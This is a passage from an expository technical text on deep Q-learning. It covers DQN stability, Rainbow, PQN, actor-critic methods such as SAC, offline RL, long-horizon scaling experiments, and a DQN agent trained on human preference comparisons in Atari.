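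Divergence occurred in 0.9 per cent of the experiments. Small networks were a much greater source of error. They often ended well short of the best solution they could represent, possibly because a network that bootstraps has to represent every set of values on the way to the solution as well as the solution itself. Overfitting also made agents perform worse when they had few samples or took too many training steps on each sample. Large networks still did better than small ones, because their gain in accuracy outweighed the extra overfitting.

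Changes in the targets and in the mix of data had surprisingly little effect. Making the targets move more slowly usually just slowed learning, except in the smallest networks, and a rapidly changing mix of data was not associated with lower returns. Broad coverage of states and actions did help, and Fu and colleagues conclude that replay works mainly because it provides this coverage and reduces overfitting. Mnih and colleagues' 2013 explanation instead stressed correlated samples and feedback loops.

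In their experiments on moving targets, Fu and colleagues always held the targets fixed while fitting the network to them, so even their fastest setting had a target network in effect. They found that slowing the targets further brings little benefit, but they did not test an agent without a target network. Their result therefore does not contradict the 2018 Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, in which target networks prevented many unrealistic values.

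### From DQN to Rainbow

DQN's successors kept the Q-learning target and changed the parts around it. Hessel and colleagues combined six of these changes in an agent called Rainbow. The table gives median scores on the human scale over 57 games.

| Agent | Main change | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | | 79% |
| Double DQN | Chooses the next action with one network and values it with the other | 117% |
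| Noisy DQN | Explores by means of random noise inside the network | 118% |
| Prioritised double DQN | Replays transitions with large TD errors more often | 140% |
| Dueling double DQN | Estimates the state value and the advantages separately | 151% |
| Distributional DQN | Predicts the whole distribution of returns | 164% |
| Rainbow | Combines all of these with multi-step targets | 223% |

Prioritised replay samples each transition with a probability proportional to a power of its last absolute TD error, on the assumption that the agent has most to learn where its estimate was most wrong. One weakness is that transitions with random outcomes keep producing large errors after the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

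A dueling network has two branches, one estimating a value V(s) for the state and the other an advantage A(s,a) for each action, and combines them as Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (the average of A over all actions). For the opening token of the two-token language, where Q* is 1 for token A and 0.8 for token B, the state branch would learn 0.9, and the advantages after subtracting their average would be +0.1 and −0.1. Any experience in a state improves the estimates for all its actions because they share V(s). This V is the unweighted average of Q over the actions, so it matches the state value defined earlier only for a policy that chooses uniformly.

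Distributional Q-learning replaces the single expected return with probabilities for 51 possible returns, which in Rainbow range from −10 to 10. An ordinary Q-value of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed return of 0.5 or an even chance of 0 or 1, and the distribution distinguishes these cases. The agent still chooses the action with the highest mean return.

Multi-step learning adds up the rewards of several steps (three in Rainbow) before taking the maximum. Rewards affect the values of earlier states sooner and the agent bootstraps less, but learning is no longer fully off-policy. In the two-token language, the two-step target for an opening A is 1 when the stored answer is AA and 0 when it is AB. If both are equally common, the value of A settles at 0.5, its value under the uniform policy, rather than at its Q* value of 1. As in SARSA, a bad second token now lowers the value of the first.

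Rainbow reached DQN's final score after 7 million frames, while a full run takes 200 million. To see which parts were responsible, Hessel and colleagues removed them one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning lowered performance the most, and the full agent beat either reduced version on 53 of the 57 games. Without the distributional part, the agent showed no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, then fell behind. Noisy exploration helped overall but hurt in some games. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning hardly changed the median score.

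Overestimation may still be harmful despite this result. Rainbow cannot predict a return above 10, and the returns it obtained were often higher, so its estimates were generally too low. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this ceiling counteracts overestimation in place of double Q-learning, which might matter again if the range were wider. An ablation measures only what a component adds to one combination. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes Rainbow as a set of repairs for different faults and advises against adding mechanisms at random.

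The ranking also depends on how much data the agents have. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained several of these agents on only 100,000 interactions per game. The 2016 dueling network's median score was 23 per cent of the human level, compared with 9 per cent for C51, the original distributional agent, and 5 per cent for IQN, one of its successors. Korkmaz's explanation is that a distribution takes more data to learn than an average. Many later papers on learning from little data had compared their methods with distributional agents but not with the dueling network, which made their progress look larger than it was. The dueling network's advantage is less clear on other measures, since Double DQN and C51 both had slightly higher mean scores.

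*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that by 2020 a descendant of these agents, with an additional controller that adjusted how it learned in each game, had succeeded in all 57 games. Another descendant, DQfD, also learns from human demonstrations and appears below in an experiment on human preferences. All of these agents choose from a short list of actions. Continuous actions can't be listed this way, so they need the methods of the next section.

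### Training without a replay buffer or target network

Ten years after the *Nature* paper, researchers were still studying why DQN is unstable. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) attributes the instability to bias that bootstrapping amplifies, noise that changes which action looks best, and networks that lose their ability to learn over long training. It recommends controlling these together because they contribute to one another.

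*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents a simpler algorithm called PQN (parallelised Q-network), which has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. PQN plays many copies of a game at once, learns from the batch of experience they produce and then discards the batch. The copies are at different points in the game, so each batch is varied without a store of old data. PQN is still off-policy, since it explores with epsilon-greedy while its targets use the maximum Q-value, but its data always comes from a recent policy.

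PQN's stability depends mainly on layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. The two-state example shows why this might help. There w diverged because changing it altered the estimated value of state 2 twice as much as that of state 1. If both states had a feature of size 1, each update of state 1 would multiply w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 − 1) = 0.999, and w would shrink towards zero. Layer normalisation similarly limits the overall size of a network's internal features, whatever data the agent learns from.

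Gallici and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They split the possible instability into a part due to off-policy data and a part due to the network's nonlinearity. With layer normalisation, the nonlinear part disappears as the network becomes wider. A limited off-policy part remains, and a small penalty on large weights in the last layer (ℓ2 regularisation) cancels it. A sufficiently wide network with both layer normalisation and this penalty therefore converges without a target network. The combination was stable on Baird's counterexample, a problem designed in 1995 to make such methods diverge, and most of the benefit came from the normalisation.

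This guarantee is weaker than the one for the table. The theorem establishes convergence to a point where the average update is zero, but the values there may differ from Q*. It assumes that the weights stay within fixed bounds and that the data comes from a source with a stable long-run distribution, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour. It also requires a sufficiently wide network. Outside Baird's problem, the experiments used layer normalisation without the weight penalty, so the evidence that PQN is stable in ordinary use is experimental.

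That evidence is strong where simulation takes little compute. On ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than the policy-gradient algorithm PPO and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. On the full set of Atari games, it matched Rainbow's median score after an additional 100 million frames. PQN needed more experience than Rainbow but only about a fiftieth of the time, which for Rainbow is around three days per game. In Craftax, a survival game with many tasks, adding a buffer of a million experiences left PQN's final score unchanged and made training six times slower.

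PQN also replaces the one-step Q-learning target with λ-returns, which blend the one-step target with longer ones. The weight λ ranges from 0, which gives the ordinary Q-learning target, to 1, which gives the full return. On Atari, 0.65 was clearly better than 0, so here too some of the benefit came from relying less on bootstrapping. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN by redesigning the part of the network that processes the image.

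PQN reached human level in 40 of the 57 games. It failed mostly in games where rewards are hard to find, and Gallici and colleagues blame its epsilon-greedy exploration for being too simple.

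## Soft actor-critic, offline learning and the problem of long tasks

DQN chooses from a short list of actions, but the force in each of a robot's joints can take any value within a range. Even if each joint is limited to a few settings, the list soon becomes too long. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, where three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions and ten settings would make 10 million. A program could instead search for the action with the highest network output, but repeating the search every time it acted and for every training target would take too long.

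### An actor in place of the maximum

Lillicrap and colleagues' algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains a second network to do the searching. This actor, written μ, takes a state and outputs a single action. The critic is a Q-network that learns much as DQN does, except that the actor's choice replaces the maximum:

target = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))

The actor learns by changing its weights in whatever direction raises Q(s, μ(s)). Suppose the critic's value for a force a is 1 − (a − 0.6)², and the actor currently outputs 0.2. The slope of the value there is 0.8, so a slightly larger force has a higher value and the actor's output rises. It stops rising at 0.6, where the slope is zero. If the value had a second, higher peak at a much larger force, the actor might never find it, because it follows only the local slope.

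DDPG keeps DQN's replay buffer and uses slowly updated target copies of its actor and critic networks. It explores by adding random noise to the actor's output. With the same settings for every task, it learned more than 20 simulated tasks, including walking and driving, and sometimes did better than a planner with full access to the simulator's physics. But it was hard to stabilise, and its value estimates were less accurate on harder tasks.

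An actor also makes overestimation hard to avoid, because it moves towards whatever actions the critic overrates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that Double DQN's remedy did not work in this setting. Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two values:

target = r + γ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) ), where a′ is μ(s′) plus a little random noise

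If the first critic overrates an action by chance, the second probably does not. But taking the smaller value biases the estimate downward. If both critics are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller value is too low by 0.56 on average. Underestimates usually do less harm than overestimates because the actor moves away from underrated actions, so their errors are less likely to enter later targets. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the noise in a′ gives neighbouring actions similar values, which keeps the actor from settling on a narrow peak in the critic's estimates.

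### Soft actor-critic

DDPG and TD3 learn a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed an actor that samples actions from a distribution and receives a bonus for varying them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises the expected sum of r + αH, where H is the entropy of the policy in each state, the average of −log π(a|s). Here α is the temperature, which sets how much entropy counts relative to reward, and not the step size as before.

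In the version most people now use, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the critics' target is

target = r + γ [ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) ) − α log π(a′|s′) ], with a′ drawn from the current policy

and the actor maximises

E[ min( Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a) ) − α log π(a|s) ], with a drawn from the current policy

An actor that could represent any distribution would make each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). In the two-token language with α = 0.5, it would follow an opening A with a second A 88 per cent of the time. The state "A" would be worth 0.88 in expected reward plus 0.18 for entropy, or 1.06. After an opening B the two tokens are equally good, so the actor chooses each half the time and the state is worth 0.8 + 0.35 = 1.15. The entropy bonus makes B the better opening. With α = 0.1 the values are 1.00 and 0.87, and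 A is better again.

The right temperature α depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in SAC it has the same effect as dividing α by 10. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically in their second paper. The user sets a target for the policy's average entropy, and α rises when the entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

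It is debatable whether SAC is a form of Q-learning. Its target averages over the current policy's next actions, as in the Bellman equation for Q^π, instead of taking a maximum. Haarnoja and colleagues distinguish SAC from their earlier algorithm, soft Q-learning, which estimates the optimal values directly and uses its actor only to draw samples from them. SAC evaluates its current policy and then improves it. Suppose the replay buffer contains the answer AB and the current policy is uniform. Leaving entropy aside, the target for the opening A is 1 under Q-learning and averages 0.5 under SAC. SARSA's target would be 0 because it uses the stored second token, B. SAC can learn from old data because it draws a new second token from the current policy.

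As SAC's actor improves, its target for the opening A rises towards the optimal value. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that with a finite set of actions, alternating exact evaluation and exact improvement converges to the best policy the actor can represent. SAC takes only small, approximate steps of each kind, so the proof doesn't cover it. Its critic estimates the current policy's values throughout training, and approaches Q* only if the actor becomes nearly optimal and the temperature is close to zero. SAC takes its replay buffer, target networks and paired critics from the Q-learning family, but it trains its critic with the equation for policy evaluation.

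SAC made learning on physical robots more practical. In Haarnoja and colleagues' experiments, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 time steps. It had trained only on flat ground but could also climb a slope and walk down steps. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve from camera images in 20 hours. When it received the valve's position directly, it needed 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO. Learning from old data has since become faster. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park (2025) cites a robot dog that learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes.

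### Learning from a fixed dataset

Seohong Park, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that a real robot would need more than several months to collect as many samples as developers use to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Someone would have to stand by throughout to reset the robot. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning entirely from recorded data. Q-learning seems well suited to this because its target does not depend on who chose the actions. However, the target uses the maximum estimated value over possible actions, which causes errors when some of those actions are missing from the data.

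Suppose a dataset for the two-token language contains AA, BA and BB but not AB, whose true reward is 0. A network still outputs some value for Q(A,B), and if that value happens to be 1.2, the maximum selects it. The opening A then gets a target of 1.2, and the trained model writes AB and receives a reward of 0. More copies of the same three answers would not correct the estimate, because none of them provides a reward for AB.

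Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that the data does not support. It adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error for each recorded state and action:

penalty = log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, recorded action)

The sum runs over all actions, or over a sample of them if they are continuous. With Q(A,A) = 1 and Q(A,B) = 1.2, the penalty is 0.80. Lowering Q(A,B) to 0 reduces the penalty to 0.31, and lowering it to −2 reduces it to 0.05. Training on the recorded reward keeps Q(A,A) near 1, but no recorded reward counteracts the penalty on Q(A,B), so it falls until the maximum no longer selects it. Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. However, it cannot distinguish a bad action from a good one that is missing from the data. If the data lacked AA instead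 of AB, the penalty would lower the value of the best answer.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues published the following year, evaluates the Q-network only on actions in the data. It learns a state value V(s) from the Q-values of those actions, using an asymmetric squared error that gives weight κ to actions whose Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − κ to those below. The target for Q is then r + γV(s′), with no maximum over actions.

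If AA and AB are equally common in the data, V(A) settles at κ. With κ = 0.5, this is the plain average, as in SARSA. With κ = 0.7, V(A) is still below the 0.8 for B, so A wrongly looks like the worse opening. With κ = 0.9, A correctly looks better. As κ approaches 1, V(A) approaches the value of the best recorded action, but it depends on fewer and fewer examples. V(A) also depends on the mix of data, so if AB is nine times as common as AA, even κ = 0.9 gives V(A) = 0.5.

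IQL still needs a policy that stays near the data. One approach trains an actor to choose actions with high Q-values while rewarding it for giving recorded actions a high probability. SAC+BC, an offline variant of SAC that adds behavioural cloning (imitation), similarly penalises its actor for moving away from the recorded action. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) compared the two methods on a simulated arm that had to move cubes. With four cubes, IQL succeeded 41 per cent of the time and SAC+BC 39 per cent. With eight, both failed completely.

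Much recent robotics research instead uses a generative model, usually a diffusion or flow-matching model, that learns to turn random noise into actions like those in the data. The model generates several candidate actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. This "best-of-N" method doesn't need to follow the Q-function's slope, and its candidates are unlikely to be far from the recorded actions. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) used it in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* with simulated robots that walk and handle objects.

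### A test with a billion transitions

A method that learns from any data should benefit from more of it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a set of simulated robot problems. In one, an arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, an arm presses buttons to solve "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, where each press also changes neighbouring lights. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agent has to reach a given goal in as few steps as possible, and some tasks take more than 1,000 steps.

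Scripts generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions by moving cubes, pressing buttons and walking around at random. The largest was 1,000 times the usual size for this research. The experimenters also made the problem easier than it would be in reality by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out test goals that might have required going beyond the data.

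The four standard methods tested were an imitation method, IQL, SAC+BC, and contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates how likely an action is to lead to a goal without using TD learning. None solved all four tasks. On the task with eight cubes, every method scored zero even when trained on a billion transitions, and on the other tasks performance often stopped improving far below 100 per cent.

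Park and colleagues then tried to fix SAC+BC, mostly using the largest datasets. They increased the network 35-fold to 591 million parameters, replaced it with a transformer, trained five times as long, and used ten critics instead of two. They also varied the learning rate, the batch size, the target network's update rate and other settings. Several of these changes helped in the maze, but none helped much across all the tasks.

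In his essay, Park concludes that current Q-learning does not scale to problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He uses "scaling" to mean using more data and computation to solve harder problems, rather than more problems of the same difficulty. He also points out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, such as AlphaGo and today's language models, did not rely on one-step TD learning. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because on-policy methods have an obvious advantage wherever new games or answers are easy to generate.

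### How errors build up with length

Bootstrapping copies part of the error in the next state's value into the current one. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a blog post on Park's essay, works through the sum. If each of D steps adds an error of ε to its target, the error at the first step is

ε (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(D−1))

For ε = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this comes to 1.0 with a discount of 0.99, 6.3 with a discount of 0.999, and 10 with no discount. The last case is that of a language model writing a 1,000-token answer with the usual γ = 1. Taking a maximum tends to make the errors positive, so they add up. If they were independent and as often negative as positive, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3.

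Long tasks also leave less room for error in the estimated values. If reaching a goal earns 1 and γ = 0.999, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of 0.368. Taking one step too many lowers that value by less than 0.0004, so even a small error can hide the difference between a good action and a bad one. A smaller γ would limit the accumulated error but make distant goals almost worthless. With γ = 0.99, the same goal has a value of 0.00004.

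To observe this directly, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock", a row of states where the correct action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, they compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 rewards before bootstrapping. Ordinary DQN's performance fell much faster as the lock grew. Both versions had similar TD errors, meaning that neighbouring values were about equally consistent, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true Q*. The gap widened with distance from the end, as the sum predicts. A larger network, a lower learning rate and a slower target network made little or no difference.

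Next-token prediction does not have this problem, because its target is the token that someone actually wrote. The full return, which many policy-gradient methods use, does not have it either. The return varies more from one attempt to the next, but collecting more samples averages out that variation, which it cannot do for a bias in the target.

### Shortening the chain

In Park and colleagues' study, the only kind of change that improved results broadly was reducing the number of steps over which the agent has to learn. They did this for the value function, for the policy, and for both.

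Multi-step returns reduce the number of bootstrapped backups needed to carry value from the end of a task to its start. With 64-step targets, a 1,024-step task needs 16 backups. This change greatly improved SAC+BC on several tasks, with no other change to the training objective or the network.

A hierarchical policy shortens the chain of decisions by having one policy pick a subgoal some steps ahead and another pick the actions to reach it. On the eight-cube task, some hierarchical methods, including ones that learned by imitation alone, occasionally succeeded, while all the other methods failed.

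Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, does both. A generative model proposes subgoals like those reached in the data, a value function picks the best, and a second model chooses actions to reach it by imitating the data. The value function is trained with SARSA over several steps at a time, which involves no maximum. Replacing SARSA with IQL brought no improvement. SHARSA therefore scaled best in this study without the maximum that defines Q-learning's update. It selects for better behaviour only when choosing a subgoal.

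SHARSA still has only two levels. Park's essay says that such methods reduce the accumulated error by a constant factor and do not remove the underlying problem. Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, proposes divide and conquer as an alternative. If the value of a goal is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach it, then for any point w on the way,

V(s, goal) = V(s, w) × V(w, goal)

Two three-step stretches in a row give γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶. The TRL algorithm in *Transitive RL* (2025) splits recorded routes at random points and favours the splits that give the highest values. Jeon and Lee's method, DCRL, always splits at the midpoint and learns the shortest stretches first. A route of 1,024 steps then needs 10 levels of bootstrapping, compared with 1,023 for one-step TD. Since the recorded route may not be the shortest, a second objective combines parts of different routes.

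The table gives Jeon and Lee's success rates in per cent. The four-cube dataset has 100 million transitions and the others have 1 billion.

| Task | IQL | One-step TD | Multi-step TD | SHARSA | TRL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3 | 3 | 78 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 20 | 19 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 17 | 13 | 53 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 41 | 20 | 21 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
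| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 16 | 11 | 49 | 55 | 45 | 64 |

DCRL's success in the maze fell from 93 to 18 per cent when it learned long stretches before short ones. Choosing random split points instead of midpoints hardly mattered. On a set of ten easier environments, choosing the split with the highest value lowered average success from 68 to 62 per cent, which fits the view that taking a maximum over noisy estimates does harm. DCRL assumes that actions have deterministic results, and it is far from mastering long tasks. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, where a robot had to complete four jobs in a row, DCRL succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for the best hierarchical method and none for the others.

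As the discussion of Rainbow showed, a multi-step target can lower the estimated value of a good first action because a bad second one followed. Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and add penalties based on an inequality: acting optimally from the start is, on average, at least as good as following recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. If Q(start,A) is 0.5 and the data contains AA with a reward of 1, the penalty pushes the estimate up, while the recorded answer AB, with a reward of 0, does not push it down.

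The same inequality can also lower estimates that are too high. If the best opening has a value of 1 but Q(A,B) is 1.2, the recorded answer AB would appear to beat optimal play, so the penalty lowers Q(A,B). Abraham and colleagues found that their method consistently did better than one-step and multi-step TD. In the giant maze, multi-step TD got worse as the number of steps grew, while their method worked well with 64-step stretches. However, the method can overestimate values when rewards are random. If BA earned 0 or 1.6 at random, the lucky answers would raise its value more than the unlucky ones would lower it.

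*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) instead trains a policy to choose how far ahead to look in each state. Across 50 OGBench tasks, this did better than methods that look a fixed number of steps ahead.

A short horizon can also hide information that the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which a greedy action earns 1 point at each of, say, 11 steps but leads to a loss of 20 points afterwards. A learner that only adds up rewards over those 11 steps will always prefer the greedy action, however much data it has. This is a serious objection to training on short windows alone. It is weaker against multi-step TD, which adds an estimated value at the end of each stretch, so the later loss can affect the estimated values of earlier states as long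 as the state records whether the agent was greedy.

### Missing data as a rival explanation

Longer tasks usually have more possible states, often exponentially more, so even a huge dataset may cover too few of them. Q-learning would then fail for lack of data, however well it handled bootstrapping. For example, the 24-button puzzle has about 17 million patterns of lights. Park and colleagues report that their largest datasets for the robot arm contain about 10 million basic behaviours, such as pressing a button or moving a cube. That is less than one press per pattern, even before counting the different goals. On-policy methods suffer less from this problem because they need accurate values only for the states their own policy reaches.

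Park and colleagues checked their data by training the same methods on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons. The methods generally scaled well there, which shows that the scripts produce useful data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task length, because removing objects also reduces the number of states, and 16 buttons have only 65,536 patterns.

The combination lock is better evidence, since its datasets covered every state and action evenly and errors still accumulated. The later puzzle results also suggest that missing data is not the whole explanation. On the same billion transitions, success at the 24-button puzzle ranged from 13 per cent for one-step TD to 87 per cent for DCRL, so the data contained much more useful information than one-step TD could extract. But a method that bootstraps less also relies less on estimates for situations the data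 barely covers, which could partly explain its success.

The two explanations also overlap in theory. *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the theory of offline learning, describes a case where the data covers the features that the value function uses but not all the states and actions. In that case, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than in the simple sum above. Poor coverage can therefore make each bootstrapping step more harmful.

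The cube tasks take fewer steps than the maze, yet DCRL does much worse on them, and hierarchical methods do better. With four cubes, switching from one-step to multi-step TD raised success only from 20 to 21 per cent. Jeon and Lee conclude that length alone does not explain the difficulty of these tasks. Accumulated bias is a problem even with complete data, but no experiment has varied coverage and length separately on the robot tasks. Both kinds of remedy still mostly fail on the eight-cube task.

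## An Atari agent trained by Q-learning on human preferences

The agents described so far received rewards that someone had programmed, such as changes in a game's score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained a DQN-type agent that was not given the score. It instead maximised the output of a reward model trained on comparisons between short clips of play. The experiment directly tests whether Q-learning can work with the kind of reward that RLHF uses.

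Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already trained agents on such a reward. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. But they used policy-gradient algorithms, A2C for Atari games and TRPO for robots, because they expected these to work better with a reward model that changes as new labels arrive. This expectation is reasonable, since A2C learns from fresh play and then discards it, while DQN keeps a million old transitions whose rewards may be out of date.

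### The training loop

An expert game tester first plays three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learns to imitate them. The agent then plays by itself, and an annotator compares pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The annotator can prefer either clip, call them equal or reject the pair as impossible to compare.

The reward model is a network that looks at four stacked frames and outputs a reward r̂. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of the rewards in a clip as the clip's score:

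P(clip 1 preferred) = σ( Σ r̂ over clip 1 − Σ r̂ over clip 2 )

This reward model gives a reward at every step, unlike the usual one for text, so the agent has much less need to carry information back from a distant outcome.

After 500 initial labels, training alternates between the agent and the reward model for 500 rounds. In each round the agent plays 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed. The annotator then labels new clips, giving roughly 50 labels per round at the start and 5 at the end, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. The full schedule has 6,800 labels, which take about nine hours of work and cover less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

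In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points. Human contractors labelled the clips in a smaller set of runs. The experimenters blacked out the score on the screen so that the networks could not use it.

### Imitation inside a Q-network

The agent's algorithm, DQfD, comes from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. It adds an imitation term to the usual squared TD errors and a small penalty on large weights. Ibarz and colleagues' version uses one-step and three-step targets along with double Q-learning, a dueling network and prioritised replay. The imitation term applies only to the expert's moves:

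J_E = max [ Q(s,a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, expert's action)

The maximum runs over all actions. The margin m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and, in the Atari experiments, 1 for every other action. Suppose the expert wrote AA in the two-token language, and the network has Q(A,A) = 0.6 and Q(A,B) = 0.9. The term is then 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.3, and it reaches zero only when Q(A,A) is at least 1 higher than Q(A,B).

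Hester and colleagues found this term essential for learning from demonstrations alone. An expert leaves most actions untried, so the maximum over actions can pick an overestimated value, as in offline learning. Conservative Q-learning later used a similar penalty, with a smooth maximum and no margin.

The margin can contradict the true values. At the start of an answer, Q* is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, a gap of 0.2, but the imitation term requires a gap of 1. If the expert had written BA, the term would push the agent towards the worse opening. The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer permanently, so this pressure doesn't fade as the agent improves. In the racing game Enduro, where the expert was fairly weak, demonstrations lowered the agent's score. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing the term out during training, which helped in Enduro but hurt in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where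 the agent depended on the expert's example.

### Old experience and the scale of the reward

DQN normally stores each transition with its reward. With 100,000 steps per round, a buffer of a million transitions would hold rewards from about ten versions of the reward model. If an early version gave the answer BA a reward of 1.1 and a later one corrected this to 0.8, the old reward would keep raising the value of BA until those transitions left the buffer. Ibarz and colleagues therefore store transitions without rewards and use the current reward model to score each batch when the agent draws it from the buffer.

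Rescoring removes outdated rewards but not outdated Q-values. The network learned those values from earlier rewards and needs further bootstrapped updates to replace them.

The other complication is the scale of the reward. As with text, comparisons do not determine the zero point of the rewards, and a program that always picks the higher-scoring clip gives the same labels whether the rewards are large or small. But Q-learning with a network is sensitive to scale. If all rewards were ten times larger, the Q-values would be too, and a margin of 1 would have a tenth of the influence. Ibarz and colleagues therefore rescale the reward model's output every 100,000 steps to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by experiment and report that the choice matters for stability.

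### Results on nine games

The table gives average scores after 50 million agent steps. The agent with a learned reward used the full schedule of synthetic labels, plus automatic labels marking the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones. The last column shows results for the same algorithm trained on the true score.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
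| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 preference comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues call the agent superhuman in Pong and Enduro, although its Breakout score was also above the expert's average. The agent trained on the true score did better in seven games, but it received a reward at every step, so the comparison is uneven.

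Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Points are rare in both games, so most pairs of clips contain none and the annotator can only call them equal. This is another form of the table's exploration problem, since an annotator who never sees AA cannot express a preference for it.

Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward, since preferring 11 points to 10 produces the same label as preferring 100 to 10. Ibarz and colleagues give this as one reason the agent did poorly in Seaquest. It never learned to surface, although bringing rescued divers to the surface earns much more than shooting enemies. They also blame the removal of episode endings, which left only a small penalty for losing.

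Human labels gave similar results to synthetic labels in most games, but clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were mistakes. Some annotators also tried to teach the agent something other than getting a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

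### Q-learning compared with policy gradients

Ibarz and colleagues compared their agent, trained without demonstrations, with the scores of its policy-gradient predecessor.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels | Policy gradient, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
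| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

They conclude that the two approaches had comparable success. The table doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because the numbers of labels differ and the ranking in Q*bert reverses between the larger and smaller sets. The largest gap, in Enduro, probably has little to do with learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues explain that their agent seldom overtook another car by random exploration, which made the game hard even with the true score.

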